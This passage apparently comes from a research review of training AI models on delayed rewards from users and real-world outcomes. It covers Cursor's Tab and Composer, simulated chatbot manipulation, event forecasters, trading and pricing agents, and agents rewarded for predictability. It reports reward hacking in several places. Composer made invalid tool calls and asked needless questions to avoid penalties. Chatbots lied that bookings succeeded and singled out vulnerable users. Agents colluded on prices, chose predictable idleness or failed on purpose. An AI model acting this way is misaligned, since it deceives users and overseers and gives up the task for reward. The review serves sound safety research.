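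Jain illustrates the reward with a model that should make a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it can lead to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

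Tab's prediction helps determine whether the predicted event happens. Suppose a programmer has a 20% chance of writing a certain line unaided, but a 40% chance of accepting it when Tab shows it. The chance of writing it unaided is below the 25% threshold, but the reward depends on acceptance, so showing the line earns 0.15 on average. The policy gradient reinforces suggestions that people accept, whether or not they already had the line in mind.

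Under a Brier reward, an agent that gives an event a low probability gains by making that event less likely. Tab has no such incentive, because it gets no reward for correctly predicting a rejection and showing nothing. Whenever it shows a suggestion, it gains from a higher chance of acceptance.

A developer can also use predictions of acceptance to choose which suggestions programmers see, without training the main model to write more persuasive ones. Jain cites a 2022 analysis which found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small separate model to score each possible suggestion and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor's best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance.

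The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. If programmers worked about as much as before, the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all of the net change was a fall in rejected suggestions. This fits Jain's account that the aim was to teach the model when not to make a suggestion, and it is little evidence that Tab learned to persuade programmers to accept more. Some accepted suggestions may still have led programmers to write code they otherwise wouldn't have.

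### Composer and its new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for a programmer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that they can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well, but not the programmer. They therefore also train Composer on real use, a process Cursor described in March 2026.

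In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, converts the users' responses into rewards, and updates the weights. It tests the new version for serious regressions and then releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. The team keeps it short so that the rewards come from interactions with the same model it is updating.

The reward depends partly on the edits that Composer makes and partly on how users respond, but the post doesn't give a formula. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on different users. With the retrained model, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The first two figures measure real programmers' behaviour, but the post doesn't give sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable such small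 differences are.

Jackson and colleagues report two failures. One arose because they initially discarded any example in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, such as a command in the wrong format. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Discarding these examples didn't directly reinforce invalid calls, but ordinary failures on hard tasks got negative rewards and became less likely, so the share of invalid calls could grow. The team fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

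In the second failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward made Composer stop asking once it had enough information. The rate of edits fell steeply until the team changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also harder for a model to get away with, because people trying to get work done will notice it. This seems plausible for obvious failures, but the team found the needless questions by monitoring, so users' reactions alone hadn't corrected the problem.

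At the time of the post, Composer usually got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The company expects the wait to grow as agents work in the background and users check in every few hours or less often. Users would then judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be clearer but less frequent. The longer wait would also leave more time for Composer's earlier actions to affect the code and the user before the reward arrives.

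### Manipulation in simulated conversations

Before any of these reports, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what could go wrong when models learn from users' approval, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They repeatedly collected conversations with the latest model, then raised the probability of responses the simulated user had liked and lowered the probability of the rest. The main model was an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training.

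In one set of conversations, users wanted to book a ticket, but the chatbot's booking tool failed with an error they couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted the failure. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In another set, users asked for advice about a harmful activity, such as smoking. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and it made users much more likely to go ahead. The user's decision was an outcome inside the episode, and training rewarded the chatbot for influencing it.

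The researchers also varied the share of susceptible users in simulated therapy conversations. They described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and had them reward it for supporting harmful wishes. The other users rewarded appropriate advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while treating the other 98% properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

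Countermeasures had mixed results. In the therapy conversations, adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the chatbot then relied more on talking users out of the trip.

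These experiments show what training does if some users give such feedback, but not how many real people would, since the researchers wrote that behaviour into the simulation. Williams and colleagues call the harmful-advice setting unrealistic, though they argue that a small minority of susceptible users would be enough. The MIMESIS results are another reason for caution about the size of these effects, because Williams and colleagues also used general-purpose language models to play the users.

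The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers expected longer episodes to make manipulation more effective, but when they trained on episodes of up to ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They attribute this to a weak training method. So the study doesn't provide evidence that longer episodes make manipulation worse.

Later work with real users has confirmed that training on users' reactions can produce behaviour that earns approval without helping, such as Meta's repeated goodbyes and Composer's needless questions. Around the same time as the 2024 experiments, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people who judge their answers to factual and coding questions. But the behaviour Meta and Cursor report is much milder than the simulated manipulation, and neither company describes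 a model that singled out vulnerable people. Meta broke down its results by type of conversation, not by how susceptible the user was, and found the largest increases in hearts in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

| System | Who responded during training | What determined the reward or update | Results with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | simulated users | simulated ratings | none |
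| UserRL | simulated users | task progress or a change of opinion | scores in two guessing games |
| MIMESIS | a frozen simulator | task success, plus coaching in one version | none for the trained agents |
| RLHI | people replying to ChatGPT, before training | rewrites based on their follow-ups, or ranked answers | a human comparison of the trained models |
| OpenClaw-RL, personal agents | simulated users | votes and hints from the next message | none |
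| Meta's chatbot | nobody; a model predicted reactions | predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety | hearts up 9.7% or 28% |
| Cursor Tab | real programmers | accepted and rejected suggestions | acceptance rate up 28% |
| Cursor Composer | real programmers | edits and users' responses | lasting edits up 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups down 3.13% |

### Serving a user or changing one

One reasonable reply is that these products exist to satisfy their users. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. On this view, it would be strange to object that Tab affects what programmers do next, since a good suggestion is supposed to do that.

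The reply is right about the aim, but it holds only if the reward captures what users want. A booking agent can avoid a complaint by booking the flight or by talking the user out of the trip. The user's next message may be equally friendly either way, in which case a reward based on that message would be the same.

A developer could separate the two cases by setting the standard before the agent acts. UserRL contains an example of each. In its travel environment, the user's preferences are settled before the conversation starts, and the agent has to discover and meet them. In PersuadeGym, the agent earns its reward only if the user's opinion changes. With real users, a developer could record what a person first asks for and score the result against that, so an agent that talked the person out of the trip would fail.

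This standard is too strict by itself, because people often have good reasons to change their minds. A programmer might ask for a quick patch, then choose a larger repair after hearing a sound explanation. A better test is whether the user would still approve after learning everything relevant that the agent knew. A traveller who cancels because of a real storm warning would probably stand by that decision, but one who cancels because the agent mentioned the weather to cover up a failed booking might not.

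Cursor could hide a random share of Tab's suggestions and compare what programmers wrote with and without them. If they wrote the same line either way, Tab had predicted their action and saved them typing, but if they wrote something else without the suggestion, Tab had influenced them. Later evidence, such as whether the code lasted and how many faults it had, would help show whether the influence was useful. Composer's figure for lasting edits is closer to this kind of evidence than an immediate reaction is, although an edit can also last because nobody checked it.

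A user who has had a month to find the faults in an agent's work can give a better-informed judgement than one who replies within a minute. But if that later judgement were used as a reward, the agent would also have had a month to influence it.

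## Forecasters trained on real-world outcomes

In most published work on training models to forecast real-world events, the event was over before the model wrote its forecast, so there was no resolution window in which the forecast could affect it. If a model were trained to forecast events that had not yet happened, such as elections, court rulings or changes in share prices, that window could last days or months.

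### Training on events that are already over

Waiting for real events is slow, so developers usually use past ones. They take a model whose training text ends at some date, choose questions that resolved after that date, and show the model only news from before a cutoff. They already have the answers, so they can score each forecast immediately.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way. They used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and 100,000 questions that a language model generated from sources such as news articles. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model headlines from before that date. The reward was minus the Brier score. On 1,265 later questions, a combination of seven forecasts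 from the best model had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market's own prices.

The model trained on questions that had already resolved, going through them once in chronological order. The paper calls this training "strictly online", although the model did not forecast live events.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 resolved questions. Before training, Mantic used research agents to gather information on each question and stored their findings as fixed prompts. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without the research and Mantic's forecasting tools,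 the gain was about 3 points instead of 7.

Mantic's result may partly reflect hindsight. Its training questions run to December 2025, but its test questions come from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025, so some training prompts probably contained news from after the test events. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by testing only on forecasts dated after the last training question had resolved.

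A third project, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 resolved questions, using the logarithmic scoring rule instead of the Brier score. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. A separate model decided how each question had resolved without seeing the forecasts, so the forecaster could not influence the decision.

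*Future-as-Label* describes the outcomes as independent of the model, which is true of all three projects. Nothing the model writes can change an event's probability, so a policy gradient can reward the model for using the news better or being less overconfident, but not for influencing the event.

### Leaks from the future

Replaying old questions creates a different problem from outcome influence, where the model scores well by affecting the event. News of the outcome may leak into the prompt, for example through an article with the wrong date, and the model then scores well by using that news.

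Developers can check fixed prompts for leaked answers before training. *Curating the Future* uses an offline collection of news articles to write the questions and to supply information to the forecaster. Leaks are harder to prevent when a model searches the live web during training, because the web contains the answers.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. During training, the model could run three web searches, read pages and look up financial data in up to ten turns. The system blocked prediction-market sites, removed material dated after the cutoff, and had another language model check each remaining result for hints of the outcome.

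Training made the agent better calibrated. The average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points. Training also reduced its search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout. Its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. But both models did slightly worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25. The market's prices, which the models couldn't see, scored 0.189.

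The agent in this project has several tools and takes many turns, but like a model with a fixed prompt, it can't affect the events it forecasts. The extra turns only let it gather evidence. Afifi and colleagues set the reward for giving no forecast at 0.55, on a scale where a perfect forecast earns 1. An agent that knows the true probability and reports it honestly earns at least 0.75 on average, however uncertain the event, so it can't gain by giving no forecast.

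Replay is still common with newer models. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* trains a model without tools on 1,024 questions about events that closed before 20 October 2025. This training raised the average reward of GLM-5.3, an open model, from 0.795 to 0.848 on later questions, where always answering 50% would earn 0.75.

### Why some forecasts drift to 0 or 1

Turtel and colleagues found that the standard form of GRPO made their forecaster badly overconfident. Without any safeguards, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 0.1 or above 0.9, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When the team stopped dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the share fell to 7.9%.

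For example, suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and in a group of two rollouts, one forecasts 90% and the other 100%. The 90% forecast has the better average Brier reward, −0.09 compared with −0.10. The 100% forecast scores slightly higher nine times out of ten and much lower the other time. But dividing by the group's standard deviation turns each result into +1 or −1, regardless of the margin. The 100% forecast therefore gets an average advantage of +0.8, which pushes the model towards certainty.

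Mantic and *Future-as-Label* also leave out the division. Dividing would do more harm in live training, because a Brier reward gives a forecaster the most incentive to influence an event when its forecast is close to 0 or 1.

### FutureWorld's daily cycle

FutureWorld, which Han and colleagues built in 2026, trains models to forecast events that haven't happened yet. The model does its own research, and its reward depends on the real outcome. The closest earlier system was UniPat AI's Echo. Han and colleagues say Echo uses live questions but rewards the quality of the forecasting process, judged against a rubric, instead of the outcome.

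*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) explains that rubrics are appealing because outcomes arrive late and are noisy, and because a lucky guess can score better than a well-supported forecast. A trainer can apply a rubric as soon as the forecast is finished, without waiting for the outcome.

FutureWorld waits for real-world outcomes. Each day, its software collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. A language model filters out questions that are trivial, unsafe or impossible to check. About 2,000 remain on a typical day, and the system selects 500 across different subjects.

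At 20:00, the agent receives questions that should resolve the next day. It makes four separate attempts at each one, and in each attempt it must search the web at least once before stating a probability. The system stores the whole rollout, including the searches, reasoning and forecast, but can't yet assign a reward.

At 20:30 the next day, the software checks the source websites for results. It records 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then gives each stored rollout its negative Brier score as a reward. Han and colleagues call this step backfilling. A rollout without a valid probability gets −1, the lowest possible reward. GRPO then compares the four rollouts for each question and updates the weights. The update covers the model's own text, including its search queries, but not the search results.

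If the agent starts work at 20:00, it begins each new batch half an hour before the results of the previous one arrive. Each batch would then be one daily update behind when the trainer uses it.

Han and colleagues ran this cycle for eight days on two graphics processors, using three open models with three, four and eight billion parameters. They saved a copy of each model every day, then tested all nine versions, including the original, on the same 500 questions on the same day. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days, though the paper presents the gains only in graphs, without exact figures. Easier questions can't explain the trend because all versions were tested on the same set, but the test doesn't separate better research from better calibration.

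The trained models also did better than the untrained ones on a daily benchmark of at most 50 questions, and sometimes beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search. A single win over GPT-5.4 means little because its score varies so much. It was 47.43 on 3 May 2026 and 21.72 two days later.

| Project | Model size (parameters) | Training questions | How the model gets information | When the model forecasts |
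|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 14 billion | 110,000 | headlines in the prompt | after the event |
| Mantic | 120 billion | about 10,000 | research in the prompt | after the event |
| *Future-as-Label* | 32 billion | 5,120 | news in the prompt | after the event |
| Afifi and colleagues | 35 billion | 2,113 | its own filtered searches | after the event |
| FutureWorld | 3, 4 and 8 billion | 500 a day for eight days | its own live searches | the evening before the outcome is due |

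### A day-long window with no one acting in it

FutureWorld's resolution window lasts about a day, but the agent is active for very little of it. A small model that runs a few searches probably finishes in minutes. If a rollout takes five minutes, more than 99% of the wait for the reward comes after the agent has finished.

FutureWorld's window is about four times as long as KLong's six-hour limit, but its agents can only search, so they have almost no way to affect the events they forecast. The paper describes storing the forecasts but does not describe publishing them.

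An agent's searches add to search traffic, so they could in principle affect the answer to a question about what people are searching for. But a day of training produces at most a few thousand queries, which would be negligible compared with everyone else's.

Events can, however, affect which forecasts FutureWorld trains on. Over five days, the system could not find answers to an average of 35.65% of questions at the scheduled time. Some websites had not yet published the result, and some events may have been postponed or cancelled. FutureWorld discards these questions. At that rate, about 320 of the 500 daily questions remain for training, or roughly 2,600 over eight days.

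Dropping questions that aren't answered in time favours events that settle quickly, as does the original choice of next-day questions. The models get no practice on a court case that takes six months. Dropping questions could also distort their forecasts if the chance of a prompt answer depends on what happened. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and the source reports the outcome by the deadline in 90% of cases if it happens but only 50% if it doesn't. The system would keep 70% of such questions, and the event would have happened in 64% of those. The forecast that maximises expected reward would then be 64% instead of 50%.

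Turtel and colleagues guarded against a similar bias in their test set. Some Polymarket questions ask whether something will happen before a distant deadline. These can resolve early only if the event happens, so a set of resolved questions contains too many that ended in "yes". The team therefore tested only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

FutureWorld could also keep the unanswered questions and check them again later. That would train the models on slower events, but the stored rollouts would come from older versions of the model, and any influence a forecast had on its event would have more time to take effect. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

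### How a forecast could reach its event

Several ordinary product decisions would give a FutureWorld agent a way to affect events, even without longer rollouts. The simplest is to publish the forecasts, which would give readers almost a day to respond before the agent received its reward. Hudson gives the example of inflation, which a forecast of higher prices can affect by changing what consumers do. Publishing a forecast would not affect other outcomes, such as tomorrow's temperature in Dallas.

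A published forecast could also change the recorded outcome without changing the event. If a news site repeated the forecast as fact, and the software that resolves questions relied on that site, the forecast would score well even if it was wrong. *Future-as-Label* keeps forecasts away from its resolver, but a published forecast could still reach the resolver through news articles.

#### When people act on a forecast

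*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes how decisions based on a prediction can affect its outcome. If a bank charges an applicant a higher interest rate because its model predicts a likely default, the extra cost can cause the default. If doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, the withdrawal can cause the death. A hospital's prediction that a patient will soon be readmitted may instead prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient well and prevents the readmission.

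A private forecast can have these effects as easily as a public one, because only one person needs to act on it. Cursor Tab's suggestions, for example, are shown only to the programmer whose next edit they predict.

A forecaster can also gain by influencing a decision with a forecast that is never tested. Hudson retells an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), adapted here to suppliers. A manager who wants a delivery to arrive on time asks a model about two suppliers. The first has a 50% chance of delivering on time and the second has 25%. If the model answers honestly, the manager picks the first supplier, and the model's average Brier reward is −0.25. If the model instead claims that the first supplier has only a 20% chance, the manager picks the second, whose delivery is easier to predict. The model's honest forecast of 25% for that supplier then earns −0.1875 on average.

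The manager gets the worse supplier, but the false forecast is never scored against the model's record because nobody finds out whether the first supplier would have delivered.

#### When a model trades on its forecast

Trading could give a model a much stronger incentive to influence events. A model holding 10,000 shares that each pay $1 if an event happens gains $100 on average from each extra percentage point of probability. That incentive grows with the number of shares, whereas a Brier reward changes by at most 0.01 on average for each percentage point. A model rewarded for profit on those shares also has an incentive to make the event happen even if it thinks the chance is exactly 50%, while a model that forecasts 50% for a Brier reward gets the same reward either way.

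Trades can also move the price that other forecasters read. FutureWorld doesn't block prediction markets, so its agents can look up the crowd's estimate. In the experiments by Afifi and colleagues, all the models shifted their forecasts towards the market price when they could see it. If such agents also traded, some agents' trades could move the price, and others could then treat that price as independent evidence.

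So far, the profits from these forecasts are hypothetical. Turtel and colleagues estimated that one-share bets based on their model's forecasts would have earned $52 on the test questions, compared with $39 for bets based on o1's. They added one cent to each price to cover fees and the effect a real trade would have on the price. The bets were simulated on old questions, so they couldn't have changed a price or an event. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that people could trade on AI forecasts, but it also relies on simulated trades on past data.

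#### When a forecaster gets tools that write

A developer could instead give the agent a tool that changes something directly. Suppose an agent that can send email has to forecast whether a public agency will release a report tomorrow. It could forecast "yes" and email the agency to ask it to publish. The rollout would end minutes later, but the agency would have a day to respond, and the trainer would credit the email if the report came out in time.

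If the system discarded unanswered questions, an agent that could delay the publication of a result could avoid the penalty for a bad forecast. Composer avoided penalties in a similar way by making invalid tool calls, because Cursor discarded examples that contained them.

Using four forecasts of the same event would cancel part of these incentives (as shown in the earlier comparison of shared outcomes), but only if the forecasts are similar and the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

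### When a deployed forecaster creates its own training data

Training a model on questions that have already been resolved avoids rewarding it for influencing events only if it makes its forecasts after those events. A company could publish a model's forecasts, store them, and use the outcomes to train the same model a month later. The questions would all be resolved by then, but the forecasts would have been made before the events, as in FutureWorld, so publishing them could have affected the outcomes. *Future-as-Label* trains only on past events, but mentions that its team is exploring feedback from deployed models.

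If the company discards the stored forecasts and has a new model forecast the old questions, the new model can't gain by changing those events. But it can still learn from outcomes that the previous model influenced. Suppose a bank's first model overestimates the risk of some applicants, and the bank charges them high interest rates that push many into default. A second model trained on those loans learns that such applicants often default. Its forecasts will look accurate as long as the bank keeps charging the same rates, even though it was never rewarded for causing defaults. Fybish and Susnjak call this an outcome feedback loop.

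Training on past events also doesn't establish how a model will behave once people act on its forecasts. One possibility Hudson lists is that a model trained only on historical data, and never rewarded for influencing outcomes, might still generalize to influencing them when it is deployed somewhere it knows it can.

Training on historical data also would not necessarily protect a model against later training that rewards influence. In Hudson's toy environment, the model forecasts the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker favours the actions with the best forecasts. When the training calculation included the forecasts' effect on the decision-maker's choice, the model learned to steer that choice. Training the model on historical data first made no major difference. When Hudson later left that effect out of the calculation, the manipulation declined, although training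 against a competing forecast removed the manipulation faster. The environment is too simple to show how quickly a large language model would change.

### Trading agents, live and simulated

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 language-model agents that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in early 2026. All ran on the same Qwen model, and each traded a user's money according to that user's instructions. Because so many similar agents were trading only 12 tokens, they may well have affected prices. But the agents followed prompts, and the paper presents their trades as a record of behaviour, not as rewards for training.

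Other live trading projects test finished systems. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that one agent returned 8.61% on Tesla shares. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) evaluates agents on live data and cites several projects that used reinforcement learning to improve a language model's trading. A limited search of research papers found no model trained on the results of its own live trades. Trading firms have little reason to publish such work, so this is weak evidence that nobody does it.

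The same search found no measurement of how much AI forecasts move market prices. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) comes close. It gives two AI models the same research estimate about a company and compares how much each changes its forecast. But the experiment doesn't affect any investor's orders or the market price, as the paper states. The search did not cover effects on people's decisions.

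The closest training experiments take place in simulated markets. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) used GRPO to train small language models on their own profits. In one game, two sellers set prices each round, and each one's price affects how many customers the other gets. An episode lasts 16 rounds, so a seller's price can change what its rival does later in the episode.

Tran and Yu varied whether the reward for each price included profits from later rounds. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model against a rival that tended to undercut it. When the reward included later profits, the model learned to match the rival's price cuts. Two copies of it then kept prices slightly above the monopoly level and earned 96% of the extra profit available from a cartel. When the reward included only the current round's profit, the model learned a fixed rule close to the competitive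 price, and two copies earned 8% of that extra profit. These figures come from one training run with each type of reward. Four of nine runs that included later profits produced agents that reliably punished a rival's price cut.

Both versions used the same game, rival, and episode length. The difference came from which consequences the update credited. FutureWorld also rewards its agents a day later, but they cannot change the outcomes that determine the reward. Agents in the pricing game can influence their later profits, and rewarding them for those profits was enough to make some of them do so.

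None of the models learned to deter the undercutting rival with a long price war, though it would have been profitable. They hardly ever tried one, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, the models learned to wage them, but in three of four runs they did so mostly in situations like those where the researchers had forced them.

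## Predictions made by models trained as agents

The forecasters in the previous section mostly predicted events whose outcomes depended on someone or something else. When a coding agent predicts its next test result or its chance of finishing the job, its own actions help determine the outcome. The same weights produce the prediction and the actions, so a reward for accurate predictions can change both.

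People may also ask an agent-trained model for an ordinary forecast that no trainer will score. If the model steered the outcome in that case, it would be because of habits it had learned on other tasks.

### Choosing what is easy to predict

Suppose an agent must predict the next screen before it clicks. It can open an unfamiliar page, which it would predict correctly 30% of the time, or reload the current page, which it would almost always predict correctly. If a correct prediction earns one point, reloading earns about 0.7 points more on average. Opening the page might raise the chance of completing the task by five percentage points, but if success earns 10 points, that adds only 0.5 on average, so the agent does better by reloading.

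Theorists who describe the brain as minimising surprise face a similar puzzle, the dark room problem. If a creature only wants to avoid surprises, why doesn't it find a dark room and stay there?

In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) deliberately rewarded agents for avoiding surprise. Their training program fits a simple statistical model to the states an agent has already visited in the episode. The reward for each new state is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so familiar states earn more. The agent doesn't write any predictions, so it can raise its reward only by changing what happens to it.

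Rewarded only for predictability, the agent learned to play Tetris almost perfectly, since a full board is unusual in that game. In the shooting game Doom it learned to dodge fireballs, and simulated humanoids fell less often from a cliff edge and a moving platform. In a maze with pursuers, an agent accepted more surprise early on to reach a room the pursuers couldn't enter, although it needed an extra exploration bonus to discover this. A reward for predictability can therefore teach an agent to plan many steps ahead.

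Berseth and colleagues chose environments in which disorder grows unless the agent acts. They note that an agent in a static environment may avoid surprise trivially, and they expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games. Whether a reward for avoiding surprise teaches skill or idleness can therefore depend on the environment. The reward also suits tasks where steadiness is part of the goal. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), a small reward of this kind made simulated energy use more consistent.

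Many environments for language agents are closer to the static case. A private copy of a repository stays the same until the agent edits it, so an agent that only has to predict the next observation correctly can succeed by doing very little.

### Rewards for predicting the next observation

Developers reward language agents for predicting observations to help them understand what their actions do. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this kind of training, describes rewards that range from matching the exact wording of the next state to checking whether an agent would act the same way in the predicted state as in the real one. Developers also choose whether the same update trains the action, and this determines whether the agent can gain by acting predictably.

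*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a method, RWML, that separates acting from predicting. The model first acts in the environment, and the trainer records each action and its result. In a separate phase, the model sees the history and a recorded action and predicts the result. It gets a reward of 1 if its prediction is close enough in meaning to the real result, and 0 otherwise. Because the action is already fixed, the model can't increase its reward by choosing one whose result is easier to predict. The trainer also drops most of the examples that are easy to predict, which would otherwise make up much of the training.

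In ALFWorld, a text game in which agents find and move household objects, the prediction phase alone raised the average success rate from 13.0% to 32.6%. Ordinary training on task success then raised it to 87.9%, compared with 81.0% without the prediction phase. RWML is similar to training a forecaster on past events, except that the agent predicts the results of its own actions. In both cases, the outcome is settled before the model predicts it.

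*VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that see images to handle tasks such as box-pushing puzzles, navigation and moving objects with a robot arm. At each turn, the agent describes the current state, predicts the next one and acts. A judge model helps compare the description and the prediction with the true states, and the agent gets a reward for accuracy in addition to its reward for the task.

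The agent could have earned more of the prediction reward by choosing predictable actions, but its performance improved. When Wang and colleagues added the reward together with a new way of crediting individual turns, the average score across five tasks rose from 0.76 to 0.82. Several of the tasks are deterministic puzzles, where risky actions have results as definite as cautious ones, so an agent that has learned the rules may be able to make progress with little loss of prediction accuracy. Some agents did exploit the reward in another way, by writing generic descriptions that satisfied the judge but gave little information about the actual state.

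#### An agent that builds its own dark room

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a much worse result. Wang trained language agents with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in ALFWorld, using GRPO with four attempts per task. At each step, the agent predicted a few facts about its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program checked the predictions and rewarded any improvement in accuracy since the previous step.

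Completing the task earned 10 points, while the prediction rewards over a whole episode could total at most 0.1. Yet agents of all three sizes ended up predicting perfectly, using all 50 steps and never completing a task. The four-billion-parameter agent's success rate reached 34.4% early in training but had fallen to zero by the 85th update.

The cause was GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. When all four attempts at a task fail, the remaining differences are mostly small ones in prediction reward, and the division scales them up to the size of any other training signal. Reducing the prediction reward to a tenth of its size didn't help, because the division cancelled the reduction. The agent then drifted towards familiar states and failed more often, which produced more groups of attempts in which the prediction reward determined the update.

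When Wang removed the division, the four-billion-parameter agent reached 51.6% success, about the same as the 49.5% of an agent trained without prediction rewards. Removing both the division and the prediction rewards gave 52.6%, so the prediction rewards neither helped nor hurt in this setup.

To help separate the effect of the incentive from that of the noise, he ran another control that replaced the prediction reward with random rewards that varied just as much but that the agent couldn't influence. Success fell to 23.4%, so amplified noise is very damaging by itself, but the agent did not collapse into permanent failure. That happened only when the agent could raise the reward through its own behaviour.

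This is the most direct evidence that language agents can learn to be predictable in ways that hurt their task performance. It comes from small models in simulated environments, and the collapse occurred only with a particular reward formula and normalization. VAGEN used a different training algorithm, which may be one reason the collapse did not occur there.

Wang also trained the agent to reproduce the correct description of the next observation as ordinary text, without any reward for prediction. At four billion parameters, success rose to 69.3% in one run, but descriptions shuffled between situations did at least as well, at 76.0%. The gain therefore didn't come from learning what actions do. This is a reason for caution about crediting improved task scores to better predictions, including in RWML. At eight billion parameters, two of three runs with the correct descriptions also collapsed,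 so training can collapse even without a prediction reward.

### Making deliberate failure unprofitable

An agent that forecasts its own success can make its forecast correct even more simply, by predicting failure and then giving up, which it can nearly always do. As the test-suite example showed, a reward based only on the Brier score favours this over an honest attempt at a hard task.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, raise the same worry about models that answer questions and state their confidence. A model could give answers that are certain to be wrong and report a confidence of zero. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds 1 to the Brier reward when the answer is correct, like the bonus of 1 for passing the tests in the earlier example. A correct answer then earns 2q more than a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence,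 so the model can't gain by being wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that a model earns the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

The proof doesn't extend to every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic rule, the penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero, so it can outweigh any fixed bonus.

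The table applies this to an agent that can either try a task or fail on purpose. It lists the average reward when the agent tries and honestly forecasts its chance of success. Forecasting zero and failing on purpose earns 0 in every column. The last column uses natural logarithms.

| Chance of success if it tries | Correctness only | Brier score only | RLCR | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
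|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.0475 | 0.0025 | −0.15 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

With the Brier score alone, an agent always gets more reward by failing on purpose than by trying. With the logarithmic score and a bonus of 1 for success, failing on purpose is better whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. Under RLCR, trying is always better, but the margin is small on hard tasks. An honest agent with a chance of success p earns p² on average, so at 20% it gains only 0.04 by trying, compared with 0.20 under a reward for correctness alone. A penalty of 0.05 for a long rollout would make giving up the better choice.

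RLCR's combined reward also changes which tasks are most worth extra effort. Raising the chance of success from 20% to 30% adds 0.05 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.10 in both cases. Under RLCR, an agent with a limited number of turns would have more reason to use them on tasks it is already likely to complete.

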